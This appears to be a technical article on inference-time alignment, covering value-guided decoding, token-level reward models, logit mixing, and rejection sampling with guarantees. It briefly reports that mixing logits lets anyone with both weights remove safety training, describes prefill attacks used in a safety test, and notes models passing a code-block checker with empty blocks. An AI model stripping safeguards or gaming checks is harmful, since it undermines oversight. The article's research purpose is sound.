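Best-of-n sampling scores a reply only when it is complete, so it uses as much computation on a reply that goes wrong in its first sentence as on a good one. A sampler that could predict the final reward from the opening words could favour promising openings while the model is still writing. With exact predictions, it would draw from the RLHF posterior in a single pass, without training the base model or discarding any text.

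### The posterior, one token at a time

Let s be a *prefix*, the part of a text written so far. The posterior probability that a text begins with s is the sum of π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z over all texts x that begin with s. Each π0(x) is the probability of the prefix times the probability of the rest, so the sum equals

π0(s) · E[exp(r(x)/β) | s] / Z,

where E[· | s] is the average over the base model's own continuations of s. Define the *value* of the prefix as

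V(s) = β · ln E[exp(r(x)/β) | s].

The posterior probability of the prefix is then π0(s) · exp(V(s)/β) / Z. Write sv for the prefix followed by the token v. Dividing the probability of sv by that of s gives the posterior probability of v as the next token:

π*(v | s) = π0(v | s) · exp(V(sv)/β) / exp(V(s)/β).

The denominator is the same for every v, so the sampler can multiply each token's base probability by exp(V(sv)/β) and renormalise. This requires a sum over only the vocabulary, which is easy, unlike a sum over all texts. The base model supplies π0(v | s), so V is the only unknown. V equals the reward for a complete text and β · ln Z for the empty prefix.

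Suppose the four replies have two tokens each. A and D begin with "Well", and B and C begin with "First". At β = 1:

| First token | Base probability | Average reward | V | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| First | 0.45 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 0.69 |

Adding the posterior probabilities of A and D, 0.179 and 0.132, gives the same 0.31.

V is higher than the average reward because the exponential gives extra weight to the best continuations. The difference grows as β shrinks. Because "Well" can lead to D, its value at β = 0.1 is 1.76, although its average reward is still 0.18. The posterior begins with "Well" 25% of the time and always continues to D. A sampler that used the average reward in place of V would begin with "Well" about once in 80,000 replies, so it would almost never produce D.

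### Why a reward model can't score the prefix

An ordinary reward model can score any string, including an unfinished one. ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses these scores to choose each token. But the reward model was trained on complete replies, so its score for an unfinished reply may differ from V, which depends on what the base model is likely to write next.

Suppose a chatbot comments on a customer's letter in two words. The base model begins with "Terribly" or "Perfect", each half the time. It follows "Terribly" with "sorry" 90% of the time and "written" otherwise. It follows "Perfect" with "nonsense" 95% of the time and "sense" otherwise. The polite replies, "Terribly sorry" and "Perfect sense", have a reward of 2, and the rude ones have a reward of 0. At β = 1, V is 1.91 for "Terribly" and 0.28 for "Perfect". The posterior begins with "Terribly" 84% of the time, and 13%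 of its replies are rude, compared with 52.5% of the base model's.

A reward model given only the first word may well score "Perfect" above "Terribly". If the scores are 1 and −1, the sampler begins with "Perfect" 88% of the time. The scores are correct once the second word is included, but "nonsense" is so likely after "Perfect" that the sampler still chooses it too often. The chatbot is rude in 64% of replies, which is more often than without steering.

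Transfer Q*, another method from 2024, completes the text for each candidate token and scores the result. This takes the continuation into account, but the score of one continuation is a noisy estimate of the average score over all of them. The method is also slow, because for a reply of 200 tokens with ten candidates at each position, the model would have to generate about 200,000 tokens.

### Learning the value from finished texts

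A cheaper way is to train a second network to predict the outcome from the prefix. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, did this for yes-or-no attributes such as formality. They labelled finished texts, cut each text at every position and trained a classifier to predict the label from the prefix alone. If the texts come from the base model, an ideal classifier gives the probability that a continuation will have the attribute, P(a | s). The sampler then uses Bayes' rule:

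P(v | s, a) ∝ P(a | sv) · P(v | s).

This is the exact rule above for the filtered distribution, with P(a | sv) in place of exp(V(sv)/β).

One of Yang and Klein's tests used the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. GPT-2 Medium received the first line and had to write a second in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. They trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings and multiplied their outputs. The steered model succeeded in 44% of cases, a fine-tuned model in 21% and the base model in none. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time. After a line that ended in "fear", the steered model wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. Both the steered and the fine-tuned model scored lower on grammar than the base model.

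*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to numerical rewards. In one version, the network learns to predict the final reward of each base-model reply from each of its prefixes. In the other, called CD-Q, it learns to make its prediction for a prefix equal to the average of its predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens, and it uses actual rewards only for complete texts.

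Both versions estimate the average reward, not the V of the posterior. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for a different objective, which considers one token at a time and assumes that the unsteered base model will write the rest. They acknowledge that this is more restrictive than the objective behind RLHF and DPO. For the four replies, using the average reward makes little difference at β = 1, where "Well" gets a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.31, but at β = 0.1 it removes D. A network trained to predict exp(r(x)/β) would estimate the right quantity, but at small β a few replies with very high rewards would dominate its training and make the estimate noisy.

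Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared several of these estimates on base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. A separate reward model judged the results on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The table shows how far steering raised or lowered the average score compared with the unsteered model:

| Source of the token scores | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B, instructions |
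|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | +2.96 | −11.38 | +3.83 | −0.09 |
| Transfer Q* | +1.95 | −4.75 | +2.79 | −0.76 |
| Value model, each prefix fitted to the reward | +19.46 | +1.32 | +14.80 | +5.53 |
| Value model, only the average fitted | +22.72 | +3.72 | +17.39 | +9.44 |

ARGS and Transfer Q* made the models somewhat safer but worse at following instructions, while both value models improved them on every measure. The comparison slightly favours the value models, because they were trained with a larger reward model than ARGS and Transfer Q* used. The larger reward model and the judge also belong to the same series, so they may share errors.

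The last row comes from a change Hu and colleagues made to the training. With little data, a network trained to predict the same final reward from every prefix of a reply tends to give all the prefixes nearly the same value. They instead required only that the *average* of the network's predictions over the reply equal the reward. This lets the predictions differ between tokens, and it worked better. It is harder to justify in theory, because many different sets of predictions have the right average and the loss does not single out V.

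### A reward model that scores tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid estimating V by changing the form of the reward model. Their reward model is itself a language model, πr, and the reward of a text is its log-probability under πr. This is a sum with one term per token. Training uses ordinary human comparisons and makes the sum higher for the preferred reply. The sampler then draws each token with a probability proportional to

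π0(v | s) · πr(v | s)^(1/β).

One pass through each model gives the scores for the whole vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward. The distribution proportional to exp(r(x)) has a log-probability that differs from r(x) only by a constant, which doesn't affect the posterior. But the proof concerns complete texts, while the sampler renormalises after every token. For the four replies, this πr gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.054, 0.147, 0.399 and 0.399, so a reply sampled from it begins with "Well" 45% of the time. Multiplying by the base probabilities and renormalising gives "Well" a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.31 under the posterior. The sampler's average reward is 1.21, compared with 1.35 for the posterior.

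The error arises because πr gives "Well" a high probability on account of D, regardless of how the base model would continue. The base model follows "Well" with A ten times out of eleven. The token rule would be exact if πr(v | s) were proportional to exp(V(sv)), but training on comparisons of complete replies isn't designed to produce such a πr.

A developer can train one such model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, multiply both into the formula, and let each user weight them by choosing the exponents. Each additional model adds a forward pass per token, so *PARM* (2025) uses a single reward model for all objectives. *UniARM* (2026) explains that some of that model's parameters are a mixture that depends on the chosen weights.

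### Tests against DPO, PPO and best-of-n

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, compared five decoding methods with DPO. All six started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the methods' replies against each other on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

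| Method | Source of the scores | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Reward model on unfinished text, at each token | 26.2% |
| Transfer Q* | Completed text for each candidate token | 33.4% |
| CARDS | Reward model on unfinished text, at each segment | 41.6% |
| GenARM | Reward model that scores tokens | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | Small model trained on rewards for single tokens | 61.0% |

With 300 prompts the standard error is about three points, so GenARM and DPO performed about equally well. The three methods that rely on a reward model for complete texts all clearly lost.

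Shen and colleagues object that GenARM has to spread one judgement over a whole reply and may reward neutral words such as "and". To find the words that matter, their method, LLMdoctor, prompts the base model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, then compares the probabilities the two versions give each token of a reply that people have judged. Tokens with a clear difference get a positive reward if people preferred the reply and a negative one if they rejected it, and the others get zero. A smaller model learns from these rewards and steers the large one. In the same tests, LLMdoctor's output was more varied than GenARM's, and DPO's was the least varied.

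The small model can steer a much larger one. A 70-billion-parameter model guided by a 7-billion-parameter model won 82.5% of comparisons against a fixed 7-billion-parameter model. Training the 70-billion-parameter model itself with DPO gave practically the same result, 82.0%, but guidance required no training of the large model.

Mudgal and colleagues steered PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, token by token, and trained copies of it with PPO and with online versions of DPO and IPO. They then measured how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the base model. When the reward was the length of the reply, steering gave longer replies than the other three methods at equal KL. When the aim was a helpful and harmless reply, steering hardly improved on them. Quality is harder to predict from a prefix than length is. Even on complete replies, the value models agreed with human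 choices only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learnt from.

Mudgal and colleagues got better results by choosing among blocks of text. The base model writes K versions of the next few dozen tokens, the value model picks the best, and the base model continues from there. For reply length, six versions per block did as well as best-of-50. Each choice among six versions can raise the KL divergence by at most 0.96, so five blocks can raise it by at most 4.8, which is about the bound for best-of-330. Choosing by blocks also clearly beat PPO and IPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, but on that task and on summaries it didn't match best-of-n, which uses the actual reward of finished replies.

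Mudgal and colleagues also combined the approaches by applying block steering to a model already trained with DPO, without retraining the value model. At a KL of about 5, eight versions per block with the DPO model did as well as 32 with the original base model.

### Steering only the uncertain tokens

Steering every token is correct if V is exact, but if V is inexact, it may be better to leave some tokens unsteered. Suppose V is too high by 1 for a wrong token, at β = 1. If the base model gives that token a probability of 50%, the error raises it to 73%. If the base model gives it 1%, the error raises it only to 2.7%, but a long text contains many such positions, and the same error at each of 300 of them would produce about five additional wrong tokens. Steering these positions also has little benefit, since even a correct V seldom changes a token when the base model is nearly certain of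 it.

Hu and colleagues therefore use the value model only when the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. In nearly all their tests, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens worked best, and steering a larger share lowered the scores. Steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked much worse. Steering about 20% of tokens was usually enough to match best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation.

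With 20–40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models matched or beat the officially fine-tuned versions on most tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Llama base models caught up only on harmlessness, because their text was not fluent enough for the other two. Steering can favour the better of the continuations a model produces, but it works only if some of them are good. Hu and colleagues also warn that uncertainty is only a rough guide to which tokens need steering, since a token the model is confident about can still have serious consequences.

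*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) presents GGRO, a method that intervenes more forcefully. At an uncertain position, GGRO computes how the reward model's score would change with each possible token, inserts the most promising one and lets the base model continue. It repeats this a few times and keeps the segment with the highest reward. This procedure searches for high reward but doesn't sample from the posterior, because the inserted token may be one that the base model would almost never write.

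Lin and Zhang tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the safety test, an attacker had written the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Successful attacks | Correct on MMLU-Pro | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 44.1% | not reported |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
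| Rejection sampling | 47.1% | 53.2% | 567 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 |

The largest gain is in the safety test, where most of the base model's continuations are harmful, leaving few good ones to select. When Lin and Zhang let the base model propose the segments instead, attacks succeeded 38% of the time. The advantage was much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, where GGRO lowered the attack success rate from 67.8% to 59.4%. ARGS took longer than best-of-64 because it runs a large reward model on several candidates at every token.

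### Keeping harm within a budget

A chatbot should be helpful without causing harm, and these aims can conflict. One can use r(x) − λ · c(x) as the reward, where c(x) is a *cost* that a second model learns from human judgements of harm, but somebody has to choose λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates λ from a budget for the average cost. Raising λ never raises the average cost of the posterior, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the budget. The search needs only a sample of base-model replies with their rewards and costs, and it reweights these replies for each λ.

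Suppose C has a cost of 1 and the other replies have none. At β = 1, C has a probability of 0.40 under the posterior. A budget of 0.2 requires λ = 0.97, which gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.24, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.18. The budget limits only the average cost, so the model still returns C, the harmful reply, one time in five.

The calculation applies to the posterior over complete texts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting λ is only a reasonable guess for token-by-token steering, because the exact next-token probabilities would require summing over all possible continuations.

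They tested the method on BeaverTails, a set of prompts with separate human labels for helpfulness and harm. For Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of budget, gave the best balance between helpfulness and safety. Best-of-n with the calculated λ did best among the decoding methods. Controlled Decoding and ARGS made replies safer but less helpful than the unsteered model's, at least as scored by specialised reward and cost models.

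GPT-4o-mini rated Controlled Decoding much higher, but its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised judges, so it may have been rating general quality both times. These results are much less favourable to token-level steering than those of Shen and colleagues. The implementation may be part of the reason, because the original code for Controlled Decoding wasn't available and Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version with help from language models.

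### Changing β after training

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model can steer without any value model, because the fine-tuned model contains the information about the reward. If training reached the posterior at β, then π*(x)/π0(x) equals exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Raising this ratio to the power λ multiplies the reward by λ, which has the same effect as dividing β by λ. (This λ is unrelated to the weight on the cost.) Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, conclude that the posterior at β/λ is proportional to

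π0(x)^(1−λ) · π*(x)^λ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 approximate training with a stronger KL penalty, and values above 1 approximate training with a weaker one.

The formula is exact for complete texts, but sampling from it requires the usual sum over all texts. Liu and colleagues therefore apply it to each token. They run both models, add λ times the fine-tuned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the base model's logits, and take the softmax. This is an approximation because V depends on β. The ratio of the two models' token probabilities contains the V for the β used in training, while the exact rule uses the V for β/λ.

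The two-token replies show how large the error can be. Suppose training reached the posterior at β = 1 exactly. The table gives the probability that a reply begins with "Well":

| λ | β imitated | Exact posterior | Mixed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.413 | 0.426 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.00006 |

Mixing works well for interpolating between the two models but poorly for extrapolating far beyond the fine-tuned one. At λ = 10, D should make up a quarter of the output but disappears, because the V for β = 1 is too low for an opening that only occasionally leads to a good reply.

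The approximation held up better than this in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then compared mixed logits with models retrained at other values of β. A PaLM 2 model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both sets of win rates suggested the original β had been too large. But a win rate measures the quality of typical summaries, so it wouldn't reveal that a rare kind of good summary had disappeared.

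Very large λ also damages the text. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the output gave instructions, at λ = 1/6 it began with disapproval and then offered an overview, and at λ = 1 it was a warning against the idea. At λ = 10 it was still a warning, but some words ran together. Anyone with both sets of weights can therefore strengthen or remove the safety training by changing λ.

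Mixing doubles the time and memory needed for each token. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a good β and then retraining once at that value. Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits avoids this overhead but gave worse results.

*REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture to increase the effect of a user's stated preferences, such as a dislike of games, on a model's replies. It needs only one model, run with and without the preference in the prompt. Each complete reply is scored by λ times its log-probability with the preference in the prompt plus (1 − λ) times its log-probability without it, and best-of-n ranks the replies by this score. Ranking doesn't require renormalisation, so it avoids the error from mixing token by token.

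### Speed and access

A value model or token-level reward model runs at every steered token. If it is as large as the base model, it roughly doubles the computation, which is far less than best-of-16 requires. Users can also read the reply as the base model writes it, and block steering delays the text by only one block at a time.

Token-level steering needs the base model's logits but not its weights. Open models provide logits, but a company that serves a model through an API may not. A logit bias like OpenAI's is no substitute, because it stays the same for the whole reply, while V changes with every prefix. The guide must also use the same tokens as the base model so that the sampler can multiply the two models' probabilities.

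Each base model has its own V, since V is an average over that model's continuations, but in practice an estimate trained for one model works quite well for others. Mudgal and colleagues used a value model trained for PaLM 2-XXS to choose blocks from two larger PaLM 2 models. Without being retrained, it performed about as well as best-of-n. A company that replaces its base model every few months may therefore be able to keep its value model, whereas it would have to repeat RLHF or DPO each time.

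Yang and Klein warn that steering can't guarantee that every output has the desired attribute. Their classifier is only an estimate, and it may give a high score to a prefix that has no acceptable continuation. To save time, their sampler considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, which may exclude the token that would have led to an acceptable output.

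## Requiring a word in every text: why training alone gives no guarantee

Fine-tuned and steered models both occasionally miss their targets, but some requirements must be met every time. For example, a summary for a hospital must name the drug, or a press release must never name a certain client. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) studies such rules with a deliberately simple example, requiring every text to contain the word "amazing". The ideal output is the filtered distribution, which keeps only the texts with the word, in their original proportions.

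Fine-tuning falls short of this ideal because the penalty for a violation is finite, a softmax never outputs zero, and some filtered distributions would take too much computation to write token by token. Removing one of these obstacles doesn't remove the others.

### The penalty is finite

Suppose a developer tries to forbid reply A by giving it a reward of −5 and the other three replies a reward of 0. At β = 1, the RLHF posterior multiplies A's base probability of 0.5 by e^−5, which leaves A a weight of 0.0034 against 0.5 for the other three combined. A model that reaches this optimum exactly still returns A in 0.67% of its replies. With a reward of −10, a service that writes a million replies a day would still return A about 45 times a day.

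More texts still lack the word after training when the base model seldom uses it. Gemma-2B, the small Google model in the "amazing" experiment, uses the word in only 0.23% of short texts. With a 5-point penalty for leaving it out, 75% of texts at the optimum still lack the word. With a 10-point penalty, 1.9% do.

A developer can choose a larger c. With c at 100 points, fewer than one text in 10^40 would lack the word at the optimum, which is practically a guarantee. But training would have to bring the network to that optimum.

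### A softmax never outputs zero

Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning with PPO, DPO or imitation of good examples can't rule out any text that the base model could write, because every token keeps some probability.

A tiny probability of breaking the rule might be as good as zero, but it is hard to reach by training. Suppose a developer collects texts that don't contain the word "bad" and trains the model to imitate them. Each training step lowers the logit of "bad" by an amount proportional to the probability the word still has, so the reductions shrink as the word gets rarer. If nothing else changes, the probability falls roughly as one over the number of steps, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as much training. Reinforcement learning penalises violations directly, but only the ones it samples. Once the model breaks the rule in only one reply out of ten million, a run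 of two million replies has an 82% chance of containing no violation.

Top-k and top-p sampling set some token probabilities to zero, but they do this during decoding and regardless of the rule, so "bad" can still be sampled wherever it is among the likelier tokens. Software can also mask a chosen token at every step, but this too is decoding-time control rather than training.

### Some filtered distributions are out of reach

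Kim and colleagues prove that even a network that could output exact zeros couldn't match every filtered distribution. Their theorem concerns *efficient* token-by-token models, whose time to compute the next token's probabilities grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text so far. All the usual language models qualify. The theorem also assumes that P differs from NP, as computer scientists generally believe. Roughly, this means that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't quickly find out whether a solution exists.

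The proof uses one of these problems, a logic puzzle called 3SAT. A puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3" and "not x1 or not x3". A solution makes each variable true (1) or false (0) so that every clause holds. Here 1, 1, 0 is a solution, but 0, 1, 0 makes the first clause false.

Suppose a base model writes a random 3SAT puzzle followed by a random assignment, and a checker accepts the text if the assignment solves the puzzle. Both are easy to build. In the filtered distribution, only puzzles with a solution can appear. If an efficient token-by-token model matched this distribution, anyone could feed it a puzzle and multiply the probabilities it gives to the puzzle's tokens. The product would be positive if the puzzle had a solution and zero otherwise. The model would therefore decide 3SAT quickly, contradicting the assumption that this is impossible.

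This rules out an exact match, but a model can still pass every check. For example, it can always write the puzzle above followed by 1, 1, 0. However, no efficient model can pass every check while giving every acceptable text a nonzero probability.

The theorem also covers only one specially built pair of model and checker, so it doesn't settle whether "contains the word amazing" is a hard rule in this sense. Kim and colleagues know of no way to match the filtered distribution for such a rule, but they don't prove that none exists. They name some easy cases. If the rule prescribes the opening of the text, the software can write the opening and let the model continue. If the base model looks only at the last few tokens, an exact method exists for requiring or forbidding a word.

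A simple rule can nevertheless be hard when the base model is complicated. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) use a rule that only fixes the length of the text. Their model tosses a fair coin for each variable of a puzzle and writes down the results. If these solve the puzzle, it stops, and otherwise it adds another token. Z is then the probability of the shorter length, which equals the number of solutions divided by the number of possible assignments. Computing it means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. Pachet and Roy suggest that such results explain why chatbots miss a required metre by one syllable. The results are compatible with that explanation but can't establish it, because they apply to the worst possible model rather than a typical one.

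Much of the difficulty comes from the order of writing. A writer who picks the assignment first can choose only clauses that it satisfies, and if the base model draws all clauses with equal probability, the result is exactly the filtered distribution. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) discuss the same effect with a number followed by its prime factors. Writing this text left to right is as hard as factoring, but a model that can insert tokens anywhere writes the factors first and then inserts their product in front. A hidden memory also helps, because the model can store the factors there before it writes the number. A reasoning model that works in private notes before it answers has such a memory, so the theorem doesn't cover the distribution of its visible answers.

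An ordinary model without these aids can fail even to approximate the target distribution. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), if factoring is hard and the numbers are long enough, any such model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, from the distribution of numbers with their factors.

### Drawing until a text passes

Rejection sampling avoids all these obstacles. With a yes-or-no rule, the software draws texts from the base model until one passes the checker. Every text it returns therefore complies, and the output follows the filtered distribution exactly. The 3SAT theorem doesn't apply because the sampler never computes next-token probabilities for the filtered distribution.

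If the acceptance rate is s, the software needs 1/s draws on average. Forbidding A takes two draws per reply and insisting on D takes twenty. Getting a text containing "amazing" from Gemma-2B takes 435, and one text in twenty needs more than 1,300. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that nothing limits the number of draws. In practice, the software needs a cap and a fallback, such as an error message, to return when it reaches the cap.

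An average acceptance rate can also hide how many draws are needed. Suppose a model passes 90% of the time on half of all prompts and 1% of the time on the other half. With an average rate of 45.5%, we might expect 2.2 draws per text, but the true average is about 51, because the hard prompts need 100 draws each on average. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found similar unevenness in three large models. If retries had been independent, allowing five attempts instead of one would have raised the success rate by up to 51 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model. The actual gain was at most 22 to 24 points. The five replies were nearly always different texts, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

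Software can avoid some of this waste if it can recognise early that a text can't become valid. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, report that plain rejection often accepts fewer than 1% of texts in highly structured formats. Their sampler, CARS, records every beginning that can't lead to a valid text and subtracts its probability from later draws. The output still follows the filtered distribution exactly, and the acceptance rate never falls. When generating test files for a database program, a simpler method that recorded only its own failures sometimes still rejected over 99% of texts after 1,000 samples, whereas CARS had lowered the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100. CARS would help little with requiring "amazing", though, because almost any beginning can still lead to a text that contains the word.

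### Training the model that the filter checks

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, keeps the rejection loop but samples from a *proposal*, a model trained to comply far more often than the base model. The loop rejects any text that still fails, so the guarantee holds even if the proposal is imperfect. But the proposal affects how fast the method runs and what kind of text it produces.

Write g for the filtered distribution, a' for the proposal and g' for what remains of a' after rejection. If s is the acceptance rate of a', then every text that passes has g'(x) = a'(x)/s, and so

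ln(g(x)/a'(x)) = ln(g(x)/g'(x)) − ln s.

All texts from g pass the check, so we can average both sides over g:

KL(g||a') = KL(g||g') − ln s.

The left-hand side is the forward KL from the target to the proposal. The right-hand side is the sum of the distortion that remains in the final output and a term for the sampling effort, which is zero when every draw passes. Neither term can be negative, so a proposal with a small forward KL has a high acceptance rate and leaves little distortion. If the forward KL is 1, for example, the acceptance rate is at least e^−1, or about 37%.

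Suppose again that the rule forbids A, so that g gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Here are three possible proposals:

| Proposal | A, B, C, D | Acceptance rate | −ln s | KL(g‖g') | KL(g‖a') |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Broad | 0.10, 0.45, 0.36, 0.09 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Narrow | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

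The narrow proposal is the fastest, but rejection sampling can't restore C and D, which it rarely generates. It is worse than the untrained base model by forward KL, yet a developer who trained only for compliance would choose it.

Kim and colleagues compared three ways of making a proposal. The first is to prompt the base model to follow the rule, which needs no training. The second is to train a model to imitate the base model's passing texts. The third is distributional policy gradient, the method that balanced the biographies. It minimises this forward KL and draws its training texts from a proposal that improves as training proceeds. Their preferred version begins by sampling 10,000 texts from a prompted model and imitating those that pass, because the later stage would otherwise start with almost nothing to learn from.

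### "Amazing" texts and happy endings

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B wrote texts of 30 tokens with no prompt. With 800,000 draws for training, GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, so the sampler needed 2.4 draws per text instead of 435. Imitation did worse with the same number of draws. At the base model's acceptance rate, 800,000 draws yield only about 1,840 examples, all of them from the base model even as the trained model improves.

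By the rule of thumb used for best-of-n, each training draw takes at most about as much compute as generating five texts, so the whole training run takes at most about as much as generating four million. Each finished text then needs about 430 fewer draws, so training makes up for the compute it used after only about 9,000 texts.

The remaining distortion, KL(g||g'), was 0.633. For comparison, the researchers built a sampler that lets the base model write 29 tokens and then forces "amazing" as the last one if the word hasn't appeared yet. Every text contains the word on the first draw, but the sampler's divergence from the target is 6.06, almost the same as the unmodified base model's (−ln 0.0023 = 6.07). The sampler produces texts with a natural "amazing" no more often than the base model does, and it adds the word to the end of all the others.

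The second experiment used a version of GPT-2 trained to write five-sentence stories. Each story had a gloomy opening, and the rule required a last sentence that a classifier rated above 0.98 for joy. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306, which cut the average number of draws per accepted story from 200 to 3.3. The test covered only five openings, the gloomiest in the collection.

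Prompting also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the texts less varied. The table compares texts that passed the check. Phrase overlap measures how many four-token sequences the texts share, and similarity measures how close they are in meaning, based on another language model's representations. Lower figures mean more variety for both measures.

| Source of the texts | "Amazing": phrase overlap | "Amazing": similarity | Endings: phrase overlap | Endings: similarity |
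|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered base model | 0.057 | 0.365 | 0.458 | 0.876 |
| Trained proposal | 0.067 | 0.372 | 0.469 | 0.868 |
| Prompted proposal | 0.193 | 0.488 | 0.621 | 0.956 |

The trained proposal was almost as varied as the target. The prompted model usually put "amazing" near the beginning and wrote without a clear topic, while in the filtered texts the word could appear anywhere. The prompted model's stories also turned cheerful too early and too abruptly. Both models were small and neither had learnt to follow instructions, so a modern chat model might respond to the prompt more subtly.

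Rejecting samples from a trained proposal leaves some distortion, which a Markov chain could in principle remove. Kim and colleagues tried one, but each move takes at least as much computation as a full run of the rejection loop, and the chain converged very slowly.

### What the checker lets through

The guarantee covers only what the checker tests. When the requirement is a particular word, the test nearly matches it, although a checker that looks for the string "amazing" also accepts "amazingly". When the requirement is a happy ending, the guarantee is only that a classifier gives the text a high score.

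When few texts meet a requirement, even a classifier that rarely errs can be wrong about a large share of the texts it accepts. The base model passed the happy-ending check 0.5% of the time. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in every 1,000 stories generated, a fifth of the accepted stories would be mistakes. Rejection sampling would reproduce these mistakes, and so would a proposal trained on the same classifier.

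Even simple checking programs leave gaps. One of Vasileva's rules asked for blocks of code in the answer, but the checker looked only for the marks that open and close a block. The blocks were empty in 82% of the answers that passed, and in all of those from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. As far as anyone knows, those models hadn't trained against this checker, so leaving the blocks empty was just the easiest way to satisfy the rule. One more line of code fixes the gap once someone notices it.

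### How often trained models break explicit rules

A model that almost always complies may be good enough without any filter. How close current models come depends on the rule. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) gave two small chat models simple bans and counted how many of 120 replies obeyed each one:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | 99.2% | 97.5% |
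| No "the" | 92.5% | 99.2% |
| No colons | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| No bullet points or lists | 100% | 100% |

Llama's trouble with colons came from a habit of writing headings such as "Step 1:". The perfect scores don't guarantee compliance either, because a model that breaks a rule in 2% of its replies still has a 9% chance of writing 120 replies without breaking it.

Reasoning before answering helps models avoid forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related ones. With the rules in the prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave valid descriptions for 97.4% of the cards when it could reason first and 72.2% when it couldn't. All its violations with reasoning used a variant of a forbidden word rather than the word itself.

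Following several rules at once is much harder. Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve rules, all checked by programs. The models obeyed a ban on a word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time across all prompts. With eight rules, they obeyed each rule 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fell below 50% at seven rules, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer. Some of these failures have little to do with the rules, since Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when it was allowed longer outputs.

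The models also do badly on a newer test in which the rules come up at different points in a conversation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, gave 14 models tasks with one to three checkable rules. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every rule in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%, although leading models score almost perfectly on older tests. The rules are unusual and come from a collection meant to be difficult, so these figures are weak evidence of how models handle everyday requests. *LIFT* (2026) found a similar spread, with every leading model it tested close to perfect on document structure or the number of emojis, but wide differences between models on tables, lists and capitals.

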